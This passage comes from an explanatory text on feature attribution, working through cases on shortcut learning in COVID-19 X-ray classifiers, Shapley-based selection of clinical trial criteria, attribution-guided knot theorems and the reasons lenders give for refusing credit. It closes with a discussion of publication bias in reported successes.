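Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. To find out what such networks learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own in the same way (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative images came from one US hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between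 the sources as a shortcut, instead of signs of the disease.

The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain. One possible explanation was that images chosen for scientific papers show more obvious disease. The researchers tested this by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop in performance remained.

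Saliency maps suggested what the networks were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows that someone had added, and the edges of the image. Planted-shortcut experiments show that a map can highlight a tag that the network ignores, so the edits that DeGrave and colleagues made next are stronger evidence:

- They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker in the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one in the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.
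- They moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, which also raised the predicted odds. This suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

The edits answer the model question. The world question needed no experiment, because a printed letter can't give anyone COVID-19.

Testing a network at a new hospital might not reveal such shortcuts. Positioning differed between positive and negative images in both the original and the Spanish data, so a network that relied on it could do well on both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This is less certain than the finding about markers, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared but not how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

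A later test of COVID-19 models, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, found maps that highlighted the lower lungs, heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. It describes the last three only as possible shortcuts. Tubes are harder to interpret than printed letters because sicker patients are more likely to have them.

### Entry criteria for clinical trials

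Clinical trials exclude many patients, for example because of an abnormal blood test. Liu and colleagues, whose study of cancer trials came up in the section on proofs, built a tool called Trial Pathfinder to find out which exclusions matter. It treats the entry criteria as the players in Shapley's game:

1. Choose a set of criteria and keep only the patients in a medical database who meet them.
2. Compare the patients who took the drug with those who took the alternative, adjusting for recorded differences between them. The estimated benefit is the value of that set.
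3. Repeat this for other sets, and average the change in estimated benefit from adding each criterion.

"Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI" analyzed the records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer. Loosening the trial criteria more than doubled the number of eligible patients on average. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rate on the drug with the rate on the alternative, fell by an average of 0.05, so the drugs looked slightly better.

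Bilodeau and colleagues objected to reading a near-zero Shapley value as "no effect". Their objection is sound for a single criterion but weaker for the recommended set as a whole, because the researchers estimated the benefit for that set directly. That estimate can still be wrong if the records leave out a confounder, or if the researchers chose the criteria because those criteria made the drug look good in the same records.

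In a Pfizer study, *Data-driven trial design*, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) applied a modified Trial Pathfinder to dupilumab, a drug for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They kept only the criteria with Shapley values below zero, which made the drug look more effective. The table gives the yearly rate of flare-ups on the drug divided by the rate without it, so lower is better.

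| Source of the estimate | COPD patients | COPD ratio | Asthma patients | Asthma ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual randomised trial | 939 | 0.77 | 954 | 0.54 |
| Records, no trial criteria | 388,051 | 0.65 | 915,154 | 0.61 |
| Records, all the criteria they could apply | 4,333 | 0.51 | 115,761 | 0.48 |
| Records, criteria chosen by Shapley value | 118,739 | 0.35 | 219,580 | 0.43 |

The paper reports that the estimates changed by less than 10%, but for COPD, choosing criteria by Shapley value lowered the ratio from 0.51 to 0.35, a fall of 31%. The ratio in the randomised trial was 0.77, and its uncertainty range (0.60 to 0.99) doesn't overlap with the range for the chosen criteria (0.27 to 0.43). Some of the fall probably comes from the selection itself, because keeping criteria that lower the ratio also keeps some that lower it only by chance. Choosing the criteria on half of the records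 and estimating the benefit on the other half would remove this problem, but not confounding.

Makgoeng and colleagues did look for signs of confounding. They calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would need to be linked to both the treatment and the flare-ups to explain away the whole benefit. For COPD it rose from 3.33 with all the criteria to 5.16 with the chosen ones, and they took this as a sign that dropping criteria had not increased confounding. But for a ratio R below 1, the formula is

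E = 1/R + √[(1/R) × (1/R − 1)]

The E-value depends only on the ratio and rises whenever the ratio falls, even if confounding is what made it fall.

Entry criteria also exist to protect patients. Stanford HAI's *AI expands reach clinical trials broadening access* reports that trials with strict and loose criteria lost about the same share of patients to side effects. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the strict trials may have tested harsher drugs. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* suggests that doctors may pick healthier patients whatever the formal criteria are, so looser rules may do less than expected to make trial patients resemble ordinary ones. A randomised trial that admitted patients under the looser rules would test both points much better than another analysis of records.

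### Knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches without being cut. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot, and mathematicians knew of few links between the two kinds. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used attribution to find a link between them.

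They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic invariant that is always a whole number, from about a dozen geometric invariants. The network was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. They then scored each input by the average size of its gradient:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the network's loss and the sum runs over N knots. The three inputs that stood out were a number λ and the real and imaginary parts, a and b, of a complex number μ = a + bi. All three describe the shape of the space close to the knot. A second network given only these three inputs did about as well as the first.

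The gradients did not show how the three numbers combine to give the signature. The mathematicians worked that out themselves, and called the combination the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa/(a² + b²)

The signature is roughly half the slope. A linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the network with its full set of inputs.

Next, the researchers conjectured a limit on how far twice the signature could be from the slope. In their first version, the limit depended only on the knot's volume, another geometric invariant. Several large datasets supported this version, but the researchers then built about 36,000 knots of a special kind to try to break it, and found counterexamples. They added another input with a high score, the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. This gave a statement that they could prove:

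|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

where c is the same constant for every knot.

The proof settled the question because it covers every hyperbolic knot, the broad class the mathematicians studied, and does not rely on the network. A misleading gradient or an unrepresentative sample could have led them to the wrong features, but could not make the theorem false. The failed first version of the conjecture shows why more data would not have been enough. The theorem also describes a relationship rather than a cause, since nobody can change a knot's slope without changing the rest of the knot.

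Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, accepts the theorem but argues that conventional statistics would probably have found the same three features. Davis does not report a test of this, but it is plausible because twelve inputs have only 220 possible sets of three, and a researcher could have fitted a simple model to each.

Davis finds the second result in the same paper more impressive. It concerns symmetry, and the network's inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 nodes, far too large for anyone to inspect. Attribution highlighted certain kinds of edge more often than their frequency in the graphs would suggest, and did so over repeated retraining. This surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of splitting each graph into two parts. They proved that one such split is always enough to calculate the polynomial they were trying to predict. They also conjectured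 that any split of this kind works and checked this on more than three million graphs, but did not prove it in that paper.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders generally list at most four reasons, such as card balances that are too high relative to the applicant's credit limits.

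The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The regulation's preamble also mentions a right to an explanation, but the preamble is not binding. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further for certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It lets people ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already provides that right.

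These laws mostly concern the model question, which attribution is designed to answer. But a lender still has to decide what makes a reason "principal", and a truthful answer can change when the lender retrains its model. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,500 of it towards debts. Their debt ratio, which is payments divided by income, is 50%, partly because their income is low. One model might take off 30 points for income and 20 for the debt ratio, while a retrained one might take off 20 for income and 30 for the debt ratio. The applicant gets the same score and refusal, but the main reason changes from income to debt.

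Caraker and colleagues suggest in their introduction that income and debt ratio can swap places in a ranking of feature importance about half the time. In their own test on artificial data, the two features changed order only 8% of the time across 25 models, despite a correlation of 0.99. Credit score and years of employment changed order 12% of the time. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but never changed order, because one was clearly more important.

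Those figures describe average importance over all applicants, and the reasons for an individual refusal can be less stable. In their simulation, 71.8% of rejected loan applicants could have received a different first or second reason depending on which model the lender used. However, five of the eight inputs were types of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and the most common change was between salary and bonus. A lender could avoid such changes by combining the five into a single reason, "income", which applicants would probably find easier to understand.

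The lender could also make its decisions with the average prediction of many models. Shapley values are linear, so if every calculation uses the same background data, the average of the models' scores is exactly the score for their average prediction. The stated reasons would then be more stable and still describe the system that made the decision.

Anyone who controls both a model and its explanations can make the explanations misleading, so an auditor should be able to test the model directly.

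### Successes, failures and what goes unpublished

The findings about knots and X-ray markers have the strongest support of these cases. In both, the researchers used attribution to narrow many possibilities to a few, then ran tests that did not depend on attribution and could have proved them wrong, as happened with the first knot conjecture. They also knew enough about their subjects to design demanding tests, such as building unusual knots or swapping one marker for another.

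Mathematics makes this unusually easy. Davies and colleagues could generate millions of knots and calculate their invariants, and no hidden factor could confound the results. A hospital or lender, by contrast, has only the records its past decisions produced.

These cases cannot show how often attribution finds the features that matter, because researchers seldom publish rankings that led to no discovery. If 100 teams investigated their top-ranked feature and only the five that found something published, readers would see just those five successes. Davis adds that the knot result became famous because AI contributed to it, which gave everyone involved a reason to emphasise AI's role. Davis also warns that AI has a history of impressive successes on one task that nobody could repeat on another.

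Published failures are a biased sample too. Researchers noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors know. Caruana and colleagues questioned the chest pain curve for the same reason, but accepted the curve in which cancer raised the risk of death and suggested an explanation for it. They are probably right about cancer, but a false pattern that matched medical opinion would have passed the same check. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to record their rankings and planned tests in advance, then report every result.
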